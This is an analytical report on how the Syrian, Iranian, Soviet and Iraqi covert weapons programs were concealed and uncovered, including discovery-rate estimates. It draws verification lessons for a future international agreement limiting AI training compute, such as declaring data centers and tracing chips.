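Ordinary soil also contains some uranium, so finding uranium proves little unless its composition shows that someone processed it. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli bombs. But munitions usually contain depleted uranium, which has had most of one isotope removed, while these particles had the natural mix of isotopes. In February 2009 the IAEA judged Syria's explanation unlikely.

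Inspectors couldn't tell from the particles who had brought the uranium, when, or what the building was. When the agency concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor, it also relied on the building's dimensions, the pumps and the inconsistencies in Syria's story. Inspectors also need access to a site to collect samples. Syria allowed only one visit, refused requests to see related sites, and stopped answering the agency's letters in August 2009.

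If Syria had never loaded the reactor, the uranium particles must have arrived with fuel awaiting use, with equipment, or on people who had handled uranium elsewhere. Each explanation implies that someone had processed uranium at a site the inspectors hadn't seen.

### From one site to the others

A reactor is an unusually good starting point for this kind of reasoning because it depends on other materials and facilities. Specialists could list from its design what else the program needed: uranium, a plant to turn it into fuel, very pure graphite and, if the aim was a bomb, a way to separate plutonium. Analysts estimated that about 50 tonnes of uranium was missing, roughly one full load for a reactor the size of Yongbyon's. Another clue came from American officials, who in 2008 showed a photograph of Othman in Syria with the head of the plant that made Yongbyon's fuel.

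Finding the places was much harder. From 2008 the IAEA asked to see three sites it considered "functionally related" to al-Kibar. It didn't name them publicly, but in December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security identified them as Masyaf, Iskandariyah and Marj as-Sultan, which is near Damascus. According to NTI, the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* called Marj as-Sultan the uranium conversion site in 2011. The newspaper had pictures, apparently from inside, of equipment common in such plants. Commercial satellite pictures had shown construction activity at Marj as-Sultan in July 2008, the month after the inspectors visited al-Kibar.

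The Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that, as far as anyone knew, no one looking for the uranium fuel had ever seen it. By then, Syria was in a civil war. Islamic State later held the al-Kibar area until 2017, and outsiders could only guess whether the uranium was still in the country.

### What emerged between 2024 and 2026

The first new evidence came while Assad was still in power, and it again came from sampling. In 2024, some 17 years after the strike, his government let inspectors take samples at all three related sites. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported the following autumn that one site had a significant number of processed uranium particles, some of them consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step on the way to fuel. *Turning a Page on Syria’s Proliferation Past* (Stricker and Sharawi, 2026) identifies that site as Marj as-Sultan. Some news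 stories place the samples at al-Kibar itself, but the agency's 2025 report places them at the related sites.

Assad fell in December 2024. The new government told the IAEA that it couldn't explain the particles, and in June 2025 it agreed to give inspectors unrestricted access. On 17 July 2026 it sent the agency a letter about an undeclared site and invited inspectors to check it for nuclear material. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current head, visited with his team in August. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) describes a store of uranium metal outside Damascus and large quantities of graphite at another location. The Associated Press' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) quotes Grossi as saying his inspectors had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the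 uranium.

The IAEA sent its findings to member states on 1 September. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, lists three facilities that Syria should have declared: the reactor, the plant that made its fuel and the site where the fuel was stored. The storage site held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods and the rest in scrap and waste. Excavation at al-Kibar had uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. This settled whether the building had been a reactor, which the 2011 report had described only as "very likely".

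The agency also described the purposes of the three related sites. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), one was for converting uranium or making fuel, and another was for storing construction material. The third was for storing materials on their way to or from al-Kibar, and for "planned reprocessing activities". In 2008, American officials had been less sure of the reactor's purpose because they had not found a reprocessing plant. The agency's description points to a plan for one, but there may have been no finished plant for them to find.

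One more site is hard to connect to the others. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published a week before Grossi's visit, reported that Israel had been watching a storage site called "Site 99" for about two years. An American official said it held material left over from al-Kibar, including yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore. Israel bombed the entrances soon after Assad fell. When the Americans raised the matter with the new Syrian government, its officials said they hadn't known the material was there.

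Site 99 could be the store that Syria declared in July, but the descriptions don't match well. The declared material was mostly finished metal rods. *Syria*, by the Alma Center, an Israeli research group, also says that in August 2023 the group located a "Project 99" between Homs and Hama, far north of Damascus. If both locations are right, there were two stores. The center's later article, *The Nuclear Material Remaining in Syria* (2026), says it is unclear whether the reports refer to the same site.

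| Site | Apparent role | Who suspected it before Assad fell | What has emerged since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marj as-Sultan | Converting uranium or making fuel | The IAEA from 2008; the Institute and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* by name in 2010–2011 | Analysis of the 2024 samples found processed uranium |
| Masyaf and Iskandariyah | Storing materials; planned reprocessing at one of them | The IAEA from 2008; the Institute by name in 2010 | The IAEA has described these roles |
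| Store outside Damascus | Holding the reactor's fuel | Analysts inferred that the fuel existed but didn't publicly identify the place | Syria declared it in July 2026, and inspectors found 73 tonnes of uranium |
| Graphite store | Holding graphite for the reactor | The IAEA had asked about graphite purchases, but no public report identified the store | Inspectors saw it in August 2026 |
| Site 99 | Holding yellowcake and other leftovers | The Alma Center in 2023; Israel from about 2024 | It may or may not be the store outside Damascus |

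### How well the inference worked

Specialists were right about what else had to exist. They correctly expected a fuel plant, and their estimate of about 50 tonnes of uranium was close to the 55 tonnes in the rods. They did fairly well on the three related sites, which the IAEA had identified within about a year of the strike, although it took until 2026 to confirm what the sites were for.

Outsiders did badly at finding the fuel itself. A reactor has to be large and needs a river or some other way to get rid of heat, but fuel rods can be hidden behind a wall in an ordinary building. Even the photographs from inside the reactor, the most successful theft of secrets in the case, apparently didn't lead anyone to the rods. In the public record, no outsider discovered the store outside Damascus before Syria's letter. Site 99 is a less clear example, where Israel already knew about the material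 and the new government provided the access.

The discovery of al-Kibar also warned Syria. After the strike, Syria had nine and a half months before inspectors arrived and 16 years before it let them take samples at the related sites, which gave it time to move anything portable. Nobody has established publicly whether the fuel was already in its hiding place in 2007 or was moved there later.

No one can say that the list of sites is now complete. Inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations on 19 August but were still waiting for sample results, according to Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*. Investigators have not recovered the program's technical records. Zappei and Colborne (2026), in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, quote the Institute's view that the new findings contained no surprises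 and didn't reveal the full scope of the project or of North Korea's part in it. The fuel plant fits Lewis's 2008 suspicion that outsiders were underestimating what the Syrians could do for themselves, though North Koreans may have helped build it too.

The IAEA's board voted unanimously on 9 September to close its investigation anyway, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear* (2026). Excavation at al-Kibar was to continue. Britain's representative, Sonia Farrey, supported the decision in her statement to the board, *Syria* (2026), but asked for further updates, including on where the uranium had come from.

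### What an inspector could infer from one undeclared data center

A data center depends much less on sister sites than a reactor does. With 10,000 H100s, electricity and cooling, a state can train models in one building, so finding that building doesn't imply that there must be a second. It is also weak statistical evidence of more sites. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding any given hidden site, they will find exactly one 20% of the time when a state has one site and 41% of the time when it has five (5 × 0.2 × 0.8^4). Finding exactly one therefore only about doubles the odds that the state has five sites rather than one.

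The chips are a better lead, provided the parties have agreed on a count with serial numbers. Suppose 12,000 H100-equivalents are missing from the count and the hidden site contains 10,000. If the serial numbers match the missing chips, inspectors still have 2,000 to find. If they match chips that the state had reported as scrapped, its scrapping records are false, and it may have kept the other chips listed there too. If they match no recorded chips, the state has a source that the count doesn't cover, and nobody can say how much hidden compute remains. This favors tracing chips through sales records, as in Plan A, over searching one building after another.

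The models at the site could give inspectors something like the 50-tonne estimate. Suppose they found 100 H100-equivalents running AI research agents on a model that took about 10^26 FLOP to train. At the efficiency assumed in the introduction, those chips would have needed about 79 years to train it, so somebody must have trained it elsewhere. The model could be stolen, publicly available, or from a declared site, so inspectors would need a register of known models to compare it with. If it matched none of them, they would have good reason to look for a much larger hidden cluster, but they still wouldn't know where it was.

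To find the other sites, inspectors would need purchase orders, shipping documents, network records and the people who handled them. A technician may know about only one building, as at al-Kibar, but whoever bought the chips probably knows where all of them went. The agreement should give inspectors access to those people and records as soon as they find an undeclared site, and forbid the state to move chips or erase drives in the meantime. Computers may leave no evidence as durable as uranium dust, so a nine-month delay like the one in Syria could ruin an investigation.

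Inspectors should also avoid revealing the first site they discover until they are ready to visit every other site with the same buyer, builder or operator, preferably on the same day. If some chips are still missing after those visits, inspectors should keep counting them as hidden compute. Syria's fuel turned up because a new government had no reason to protect the old one's secrets, and an agreement between the United States and China can't rely on a similar change of government.

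## Is a secret site found before it starts work? Iran's Fordow plant

Foreign governments got clear evidence of what al-Kibar was only months before the reactor could have started. They had more time with Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain. When Iran reported the plant to the IAEA in September 2009, it had installed no centrifuges there and didn't plan to start operating until 2011. But intelligence agencies had watched the mountain for years before they were confident about what was inside. Iran and the IAEA also disagreed about when Iran should have reported the plant.

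### A plant for 3,000 centrifuges

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and weapons use about 90%, but the same machines can produce both. Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz, was secret until 2002. After that, inspectors visited it regularly and would probably have noticed any attempt to make weapon-grade uranium. A second, secret plant was therefore the obvious route to a bomb, according to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), and intelligence agencies spent several years looking for one.

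Fordow is about 20 kilometers north of the city of Qom, on a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's military. Five tunnels lead into the mountain, and Cotovio and Lendon's *Here's what we know about Iran's Fordow nuclear site* puts the main halls 80 to 90 meters underground. Iran's civilian nuclear agency, the Atomic Energy Organization, managed the project. Only the agency's most senior officials knew about Fordow, according to the US government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*.

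Iran planned about 3,000 centrifuges for Fordow and about 50,000 for Natanz. Three thousand are far too few to keep a power reactor fueled, but American officials thought they could make enough uranium for one or two weapons a year. FAS's *Figuring Out Fordow* argues that the plant was too small to be much use even for weapons, and that it may have been one of several secret plants. According to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009), the Institute for Science and International Security calculated up to twice as much output.

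### Why the tunnels didn't give it away

Anyone could buy satellite pictures of the site. *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) compared several for the Institute. The site had no tunnels in February 2000. By June 2004 it had two covered entrances and a pile of excavated earth, and little changed until early 2006. In June 2007 construction materials lay outside the entrances. By January 2009 the digging was much more extensive, and by late September Iran had covered both the new excavation and the entrances.

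Nothing in the early pictures pointed to uranium enrichment. Iran's military had many tunnels like these, as Brannan notes in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran*, and this one could have held missiles or ammunition. Al-Kibar's reactor needed a river to cool it, but centrifuges can go into any large enough tunnel, and the pipes that identify an enrichment plant are all indoors. The building Iran put up outside had transformers and water chillers, which many underground facilities would need.

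Syria had kept visible air defenses away from al-Kibar, but at Fordow the Revolutionary Guard put an anti-aircraft missile battery at the foot of the mountain. Analysts trying to work out what the missiles were protecting then noticed the excavation, according to Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*. Fordow was one of several suspicious places, and Global Issues' *Iran Uses Fear of Covert Nuclear Sites to Deter Attack* (2010) counts more than a dozen tunnel sites under close watch.

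At the White House briefing, an official claimed that the United States had known "from the very beginning" that Iran intended to build a secret centrifuge plant. The official offered no evidence, and conceded that early construction "could have multiple uses", which was one reason the governments had waited to go public. The *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, which the US government issued the same day, says the government did not have "high confidence" until earlier in 2009.

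Gareth Porter, a journalist skeptical of the American account, found a bigger problem with it in a November 2007 estimate by the US intelligence agencies (Porter 2009). The agencies judged that Iran had probably stopped its covert enrichment work in 2003 and probably hadn't restarted it by mid-2007. They could hardly have written that if they already believed Iran was building a secret enrichment plant near Qom. Porter concludes that construction hadn't begun. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Waiting for Answers on Fordo*, suggest that the United States may instead have been unsure what Iran was building, which fits better with the building materials in the June 2007 picture. Porter is probably right that the agencies understood the site later than officials implied, but he is probably wrong about when the work started.

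### The letter and the first inspection

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it had decided to build a new pilot plant, which would enrich uranium to no more than 5%. It gave few details and promised more "in an appropriate and due time". American, British and French officials briefed the agency on the 24th, and their leaders announced the discovery the next day. The Americans believed that Iran had written because it had learned that they knew about the plant. That is plausible after Iran's years of silence, but the American government's own Q&A gives "We do not know" as the reason Iran came forward when it did.

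Inspectors arrived on 26 October, five weeks after the letter. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports that Iran let them into every part of the plant, where they took photographs and environmental samples. They found mounting pads, pipes and electrical cabinets for 16 cascades (groups of linked centrifuges). The layout matched Iran's description and the details other governments had supplied.

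Each cascade was to have about 190 machines, compared with 164 at Natanz. According to a diplomat quoted in Crail's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, Iranian officials said they had to fit the cascades into the available space, and argued that this showed the tunnel wasn't originally meant for enrichment.

Albright, Pabian and Stricker give a more incriminating account in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, published ten years later. They write that workers in one of the two halls were tearing out the pipes and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium. Some inspectors suspected that the hall had been designed for weapon-grade uranium. Containers of highly enriched uranium have to be small, because too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction,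 so a plant making it needs less room in that area. The agency's 2009 report mentions none of this, and Albright and colleagues acknowledge that some evidence contradicts the inspectors' conclusion. If those inspectors were right, Iran used the five weeks before the visit to start converting the plant.

### When did Iran start building it?

The start date matters because of a rule about reporting new plants, which Iran accepted in February 2003 and renounced on 29 March 2007. There are four main versions of the start date.

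| Version | Start of work | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Second half of 2007 | A letter stating that Iran's civil defense organization handed over an existing tunnel | Building materials were already there in June 2007 |
| Commercial pictures | Between January 2006 and June 2007, later narrowed to June 2006–June 2007 | No activity in the earlier picture, and materials in the later one | They can't show when Iran made the decision |
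| IAEA | Work in 2002–2004, then again from 2006 | Satellite pictures; other governments also alleged that design work began in 2006 | The purpose of the earlier digging is unclear |
| Nuclear archive | As early as 2002 | Iranian documents and a photograph of the site | Nothing on the plant after 2003 |

Iran's version is also inconsistent. Porter quotes the head of Iran's nuclear agency as saying that the agency took over the site in 2008, which contradicts the later letter. Barzashka and Oelrich found that the website of the village of Fordow, after which Iran named the plant, gave the year as 2006.

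In *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (2009), Brannan estimates from the materials visible in June 2007 that work had begun at least several weeks earlier. This casts doubt on Iran's date but doesn't prove that work started before 29 March. The IAEA's finding that construction resumed in 2006 is better evidence that it did.

The archive contains Iranian nuclear documents that Israel seized in early 2018. According to Albright and colleagues, it ties the site to the Amad Plan, an Iranian program of the early 2000s to make five nuclear weapons. A photograph labeled with the code name Al Ghadir matches Fordow's support buildings, and tunnel diagrams match its entrances. A draft order would have made the defense ministry responsible, in place of the civilian agency, for enriching uranium from 3% to over 90%. The plant could have made about three times as much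 weapon-grade material from 3% uranium as from natural uranium.

Israel and several of the archive's analysts oppose Iran's program. Albright and colleagues end by criticizing the world for tolerating the plant. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2019), a Washington group that campaigned against the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, published the same analysis. This opposition is a reason for caution about the analysts' claims on Iran's intentions between 2003 and 2009, a period for which they had no archive documents about the plant and relied on the inspectors' suspicions. It is not a reason to dismiss a photograph that others can compare with satellite pictures. The Institute also changed its view because of the archive, having earlier thought that the first tunnels probably had nothing to do with enrichment.

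Judging by the evidence, Iran most likely started digging the site for the weapons plan, left it largely alone after 2004, and returned to it in 2006 under civilian management. What Iran meant to make there when it returned is less certain.

### The duty to report a new plant

The early reporting duty described in the introduction is called modified Code 3.1. It replaced a 1976 version that set the deadline at 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

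In March 2007 Iran told the IAEA that it was going back to the 1976 version, because its parliament had never ratified the new one. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, argued in 2009 that Iran had therefore reported Fordow early, and he thought it deserved appreciation for doing so. Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* quotes him telling reporters, "We have done it 18 months ahead."

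The IAEA replied that under Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement neither side could change such arrangements alone, and that nothing in the agreement allowed a state to suspend them. Arms Control Wonk's *Qom, In The Basement* (2009) reprints the agency's reasoning, under which Iran was late even if it made the decision in the second half of 2007. The IAEA has the better argument, particularly since Iran had already sent the agency design information for a reactor under the modified rule. The United States added that Iran had begun construction before renouncing the rule, and so had broken it even under Iran's own interpretation.

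Barzashka and Oelrich point out that Iran could still answer that it had only been digging a hole and had decided much later to put centrifuges in it. Satellite images can't show when Iran made that decision, so the IAEA asked to speak to the project manager and the designers, and to see the original drawings.

In November 2009 the agency's board voted 25 to 3, with six abstentions, to call on Iran to stop construction. Iran finished the plant anyway. Renouncing the rule had at least one drawback for Iran, because outside analysts took it as a reason to look harder for secret sites.

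### Protection from attack

Iran told the IAEA that it built Fordow as a "contingency enrichment plant" so that work could continue if Natanz was bombed. The fear had some basis. Porter notes that the United States began a naval exercise with two aircraft carriers in the Persian Gulf on 27 March 2007, two days before Iran renounced the reporting rule. An Iranian politician said at the time that information about nuclear sites could be "misused by the Americans", and design drawings would help someone planning an air raid.

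That explains why Iran would build the plant deep underground and why it might not disclose it. But a state that wanted a secret weapons plant would have done both too. One Iranian website argued that a protected second plant would deter an attack on Natanz, but the plant could have deterred attackers only if they knew it existed.

Iran was right to expect an attack, whatever it originally meant to make at Fordow. In June 2025, long after Fordow had become a declared site, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities during a 12-day war. American B-2 bombers attacked Fordow, and The War Zone's *Iran's Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes* describes signs that Iran had blocked the entrances a few days earlier. Another war began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, and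 nuclear facilities were attacked again. The American targets included tunnel entrances at Natanz.

### How inspectors lost count of the centrifuges

The IAEA had lost much of its knowledge of Iran's program before the bombing. Schiff (2026), in *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline*, traces the loss to February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 deal. By June 2022 Iran had removed the remaining cameras installed under that deal, including those monitoring centrifuge production. The agency says the lost knowledge is "not possible to restore".

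Without production figures for those years, inspectors can't compare the number of centrifuges Iran made with the number they can account for. Schiff cites an Iran Watch estimate that Iran would have more than 1,300 unaccounted-for advanced centrifuges if it made 10% more than it installed at declared sites between February 2021 and May 2025. The 10% is an assumption, since nobody outside Iran knows the real percentage, and assuming 5% would give about 650.

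The bombing made such machines more important, because most of the ones inspectors knew about were probably destroyed or damaged. It also interrupted the accounting for Iran's uranium. Just before the strikes, the country had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Schiff doubts that even a cooperative Iranian government could now give a complete account, since the strikes probably destroyed records and Israel has killed key scientists.

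In June 2026 the United States and Iran gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a nuclear deal. By November inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and in the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. They still have almost nothing to check. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

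Analysts face the Fordow problem again at Pickaxe Mountain, where Iran has been digging since 2020, deeper than at Fordow. According to a study described by Iran International, public evidence couldn't show whether Iran intended the site for centrifuge assembly, enrichment or other nuclear work. Inspectors have never been there. Schiff wants any new deal to give them access to the site and to restore the early reporting rule.

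### Declaring a data center before the chips arrive

An early declaration would matter more for a data center than it did for Fordow. With 3,000 centrifuges, Iran would have needed months at least to enrich enough uranium for a weapon, so inspectors who arrived shortly after the plant started might still have been in time. A data center with 10,000 H100s could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement in about three days. If the duty to declare began when the chips arrived, a state could legally build everything else in secret, and inspectors might arrive after the forbidden training run had finished.

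It would be better to tie the duty to events that leave dated records with someone outside the project than to a decision, because Iran and the IAEA could argue for years about when a decision was made. The parties could require a declaration when an operator orders heavy electrical equipment, starts work on a building above an agreed power capacity, or orders more chips than the agreement allows outside monitored sites, whichever comes first. The chip order matters because it would also cover an existing building or tunnel that a state converts later.

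The agreement should cover every large data center, including those that supposedly have nothing to do with AI. Western governments spent years establishing that Fordow was an enrichment plant. If every large data center had to be declared, inspectors would only need to show that an undeclared building was a data center, which is much easier than proving that somebody meant to train a forbidden model there. Ordinary cloud companies would have to file more paperwork, but inspectors could use the construction period to install meters and check how the chips will connect. They would still miss a site whose builder hid both the construction and the purchases.

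Some governments would worry, as Iran did, that the list could be used to pick targets. The parties could promise not to attack or sabotage declared data centers, and give inspectors exact locations without publishing them. That promise may not hold in a war, so this worry will be hard to remove.

The agreement should also say that no party can suspend reporting on its own, and that the duty to report applies from signature, even if a parliament hasn't ratified the agreement. A state could still expel the inspectors. Suppose it then installed 200,000 H100-equivalents over the next year and secretly kept another 10,000 (5%). Inspectors who returned later couldn't detect the hidden chips from the state's own records. They would need delivery figures from the chip makers, so the makers should keep sending those figures to the inspectors even while the inspectors are locked out.

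## How long concealment lasted and what ended it

Iran kept Fordow secret for about three years, the shortest period of the four cases. The Soviet Union hid Biopreparat for about fifteen years. These figures depend on the chosen start date and on what counts as discovery. In the table below, the Soviet period begins when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, the Iraqi period when resolution 687 required a full declaration, and the Syrian and Iranian periods when construction began (for Fordow, when Iran returned to the site in 2006). A program counts as discovered once at least one foreign government or inspectorate has convincing evidence of what it is. The Iraqi row covers only biological weapons because inspectors exposed the nuclear program within months.

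| Program | Start to discovery | Main tactic | First strong sign | What settled the matter | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Biopreparat | About 15 years (1975–1989) | Weapons work inside a civilian industry | The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, 1979 | Pasechnik's and Alibek's accounts, and Yeltsin's admission in 1992 | How much agent the program made; what the military institutes did |
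| Iraq, biological weapons | About 4 years (1991–1995) | False declarations and missing records | Import figures for growth medium, from late 1994 | Iraq's admissions in July and August 1995 | How much agent Iraq had made and destroyed |
| Syria, al-Kibar | About 6 years (2001–2007) | A plain outer building and very few informed insiders | Photographs from inside the reactor, 2007 | The fuel and cooling equipment that inspectors saw in 2026 | Where the uranium came from; how much North Korea did |
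| Iran, Fordow | About 3 years (2006–2009) | Tunnels on a military base | Intelligence that governments never published, by 2009 | Iran's letter and the first inspection, autumn 2009 | When Iran decided to build the plant, and whether it was for weapons |

### A rough rate of discovery

The four periods add up to about 28 years, and they ended in four discoveries:

rate = 4 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.14 discoveries a year

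If the chance of discovery is the same every year, the chance that a program is still hidden after t years is e^(−rate × t), where e is about 2.72. At a rate of 0.14 per year, the chance after two years is e^(−0.14 × 2), or about 75%.

If a state had also run a fifth program for 20 years without anyone finding it, there would still be only four discoveries, but over 48 years of concealment. The discovery rate would fall to 0.08 a year, and the chance of staying hidden for two years would rise to about 85%. Nobody knows how many such programs existed, if any.

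Four cases are too few to support a forecast. Even if every assumption were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of exposure would run from about 0.04 to 0.31 a year. The chance of staying hidden for two years could therefore be anywhere from 53% to 93%.

The assumptions are also doubtful, mainly because only discovered programs can enter the sample. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, have a similar problem with their four cases: Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty, an illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. They concede that their sample may be skewed, since every case involves a violation, but reply that very few agreements of the past century escaped violation. Even if that is true, it doesn't help estimate how long undetected violations last. Other missing cases would push the rate up instead, such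 as secret plans that states dropped after a year because they expected to be caught, which leave historians little to study.

The estimate also depends on the start dates. One could reasonably count the Soviet program from the 1971 edict, Fordow from the first digging in 2002, and Iraq's biological program from 1983, when Smithson says Iraq restarted it. The total would then be 43 years instead of 28, the rate would be 0.09 per year, and the chance of concealment lasting two years would be 83%.

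The chance of discovery also isn't the same every year. It probably jumps when a state orders unusual equipment or lays pipes to a river, and it has changed over the decades. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that detection improves in bursts after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's nuclear program led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology abroad, led to better analysis of trade data. Technology that helps a state hide improves more steadily, because companies develop much of it for other customers. Their model starts detection at a score of 50 and evasion at 20, but those numbers are illustrative, so the model can't provide a better discovery rate.

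Older cases may therefore make hiding look easier than it is now, since inspectors had weaker powers and satellites took fewer pictures. But they may also make hiding look harder than it is now. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examines centrifuge development in twenty countries and concludes that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, and that a secret program would be "enormously difficult" to detect.

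### Larger sets of cases

Sources give dates for three more nuclear programs. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* reports that the United States discovered Israel's complex at Dimona in late 1960, more than five years after Israel had secretly committed to a nuclear program. Iraq began a covert centrifuge program in summer 1987 and tested a machine just before the war of January 1991, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. The American scientist Siegfried Hecker visited a fuel fabrication building at North Korea's Yongbyon complex in February 2008. When he returned in November 2010, the building held an enrichment plant said to contain 2,000 centrifuges, according to the Washington Institute.

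Counting these as roughly five, four and three years of concealment brings the total to seven discoveries in 40 years, which implies about a 70% chance that a program stays hidden for two years. That is close to the first estimate, but the agreement is not very reassuring because the new cases are also ones that came to light. Outsiders also deserve little credit for two of the discoveries, since Iraq's program came out after it lost a war and North Korea chose to show Hecker the plant.

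Statistical studies cover many more countries, but they measure whether intelligence agencies were right, not how long they took to detect a program. Alex Bollfrass, writing in Good Authority, compared Cold War estimates of foreign nuclear programs with what historians now know. American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates. The American and British record is less impressive if many of the estimates concerned countries that had no program, because an analyst who always answered "no program" would usually be right.

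*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2022) examines nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% of the testable assessments were correct. Accuracy was very low in the late 1950s and high in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to learning from early failures. Agencies looking for hidden compute would start with little of that experience, and might make their worst mistakes in the first years of an agreement.

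To calculate a proper discovery rate, researchers would need the start and discovery dates of many programs. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* gives the construction and operation dates of 253 plants and marks those that states may have built in secret. Researchers could add the date on which outsiders identified each secret plant, but plants that nobody has found would still be missing.

Bollfrass also found that stricter IAEA inspections went with better intelligence about a country's whole nuclear program, even when inspectors checked only declared sites. This supports monitoring declared data centers even if a cheat would use undeclared ones. Bollfrass found that intelligence agencies did worse on programs that relied heavily on imports, although foreign purchases ought to be easier to trace. British and American intelligence watched Khan's purchasing from early on and still underestimated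 Pakistan's progress. I doubt this applies fully to AI chips, since centrifuge parts come from many ordinary engineering firms and advanced chips from very few factories. But it suggests that a visible supply chain may not reveal a secret program.

### What outsiders could see

Smithson examines what outsiders could see of the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programs. The Soviet program employed about 65,000 people and the Iraqi one about 500, yet the Soviet program stayed hidden far longer. Bollfrass similarly found that intelligence agencies were less accurate about larger and more complex nuclear programs. A large program gives analysts more sites to sort out and more innocent activity to distinguish from weapons work, even though a large building may be easy to spot.

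American analysts correctly concluded from scientific journals that Soviet scientists were trying to engineer pathogens. They had more trouble identifying the test site on the Aral Sea island, even though German wartime files had already identified it. In a 1965 report, American analysts declined to call it a biological test site because its grids were small and ill-defined, it had no sophisticated airstrip, and it didn't look like American proving grounds or the Soviet chemical weapons proving ground. They were looking for a kind of site they already knew. People searching for hidden compute could make the same mistake if they look only for buildings that resemble commercial data centers.

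Iraq is an unusually clear test, because before the 1991 war American analysts had to choose particular buildings to bomb. They looked for fences, guard towers, air defenses and heavy air-handling equipment. They correctly identified Salman Pak and al-Taji as biological sites. They also picked Al Muthanna as a chemical weapons plant but did not know that Iraq had done biological work there too.

The bombing missed the two most important biological weapons production sites. Al-Hakam was isolated and heavily guarded, and its layout resembled Al Muthanna's, but nobody had identified it as a weapons plant. Al-Daura was a civilian vaccine plant with little visible security, but it was the only factory in Iraq with high-level containment for dangerous microbes. The bombers destroyed a baby milk factory that had no part in the program. They also hit 19 storage bunkers, but none of the places where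 Iraq had put its filled biological weapons.

The presence or absence of guards and fences was therefore poor evidence of whether a site was hiding weapons work. They would be even less useful for judging data centers, since ordinary commercial ones have them too. Analysts got better at reading aerial pictures after UNSCOM's chairman had them meet inspectors who had been inside Iraqi plants. An AI inspectorate could similarly have its analysts meet engineers who build data centers.

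### People, documents, shipments and images

The four discoveries began in different ways. Human sources supplied most of the early evidence on the Soviet program, and shipments exposed Iraq's program. In Syria, reports of contacts with North Korea came before any image of the building. At Fordow, images of tunnels came early, but governments have never published what convinced them that the tunnels were for centrifuges.

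None of the four began with a captured document, as far as anyone has disclosed. Documents usually helped later, when investigators already knew what they were looking for. Baker gives an example from Syria, which bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral, between 2002 and 2006. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers gave its use as acid filtration. After Israel bombed the reactor, the Syrian buyers stopped the remaining deliveries. Without other evidence, the barite purchases would hardly have led anyone to a reactor.

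No single source was enough to expose the Soviet, Iraqi or Syrian program, and the public evidence on Fordow is too thin to tell. The photographs from inside al-Kibar came closest, but analysts still needed satellite pictures to work out where they were taken. In the Soviet case, Pasechnik's account made sense of suspicions that British and American agencies already had. In Iraq, the import figures did not reveal the filled warheads.

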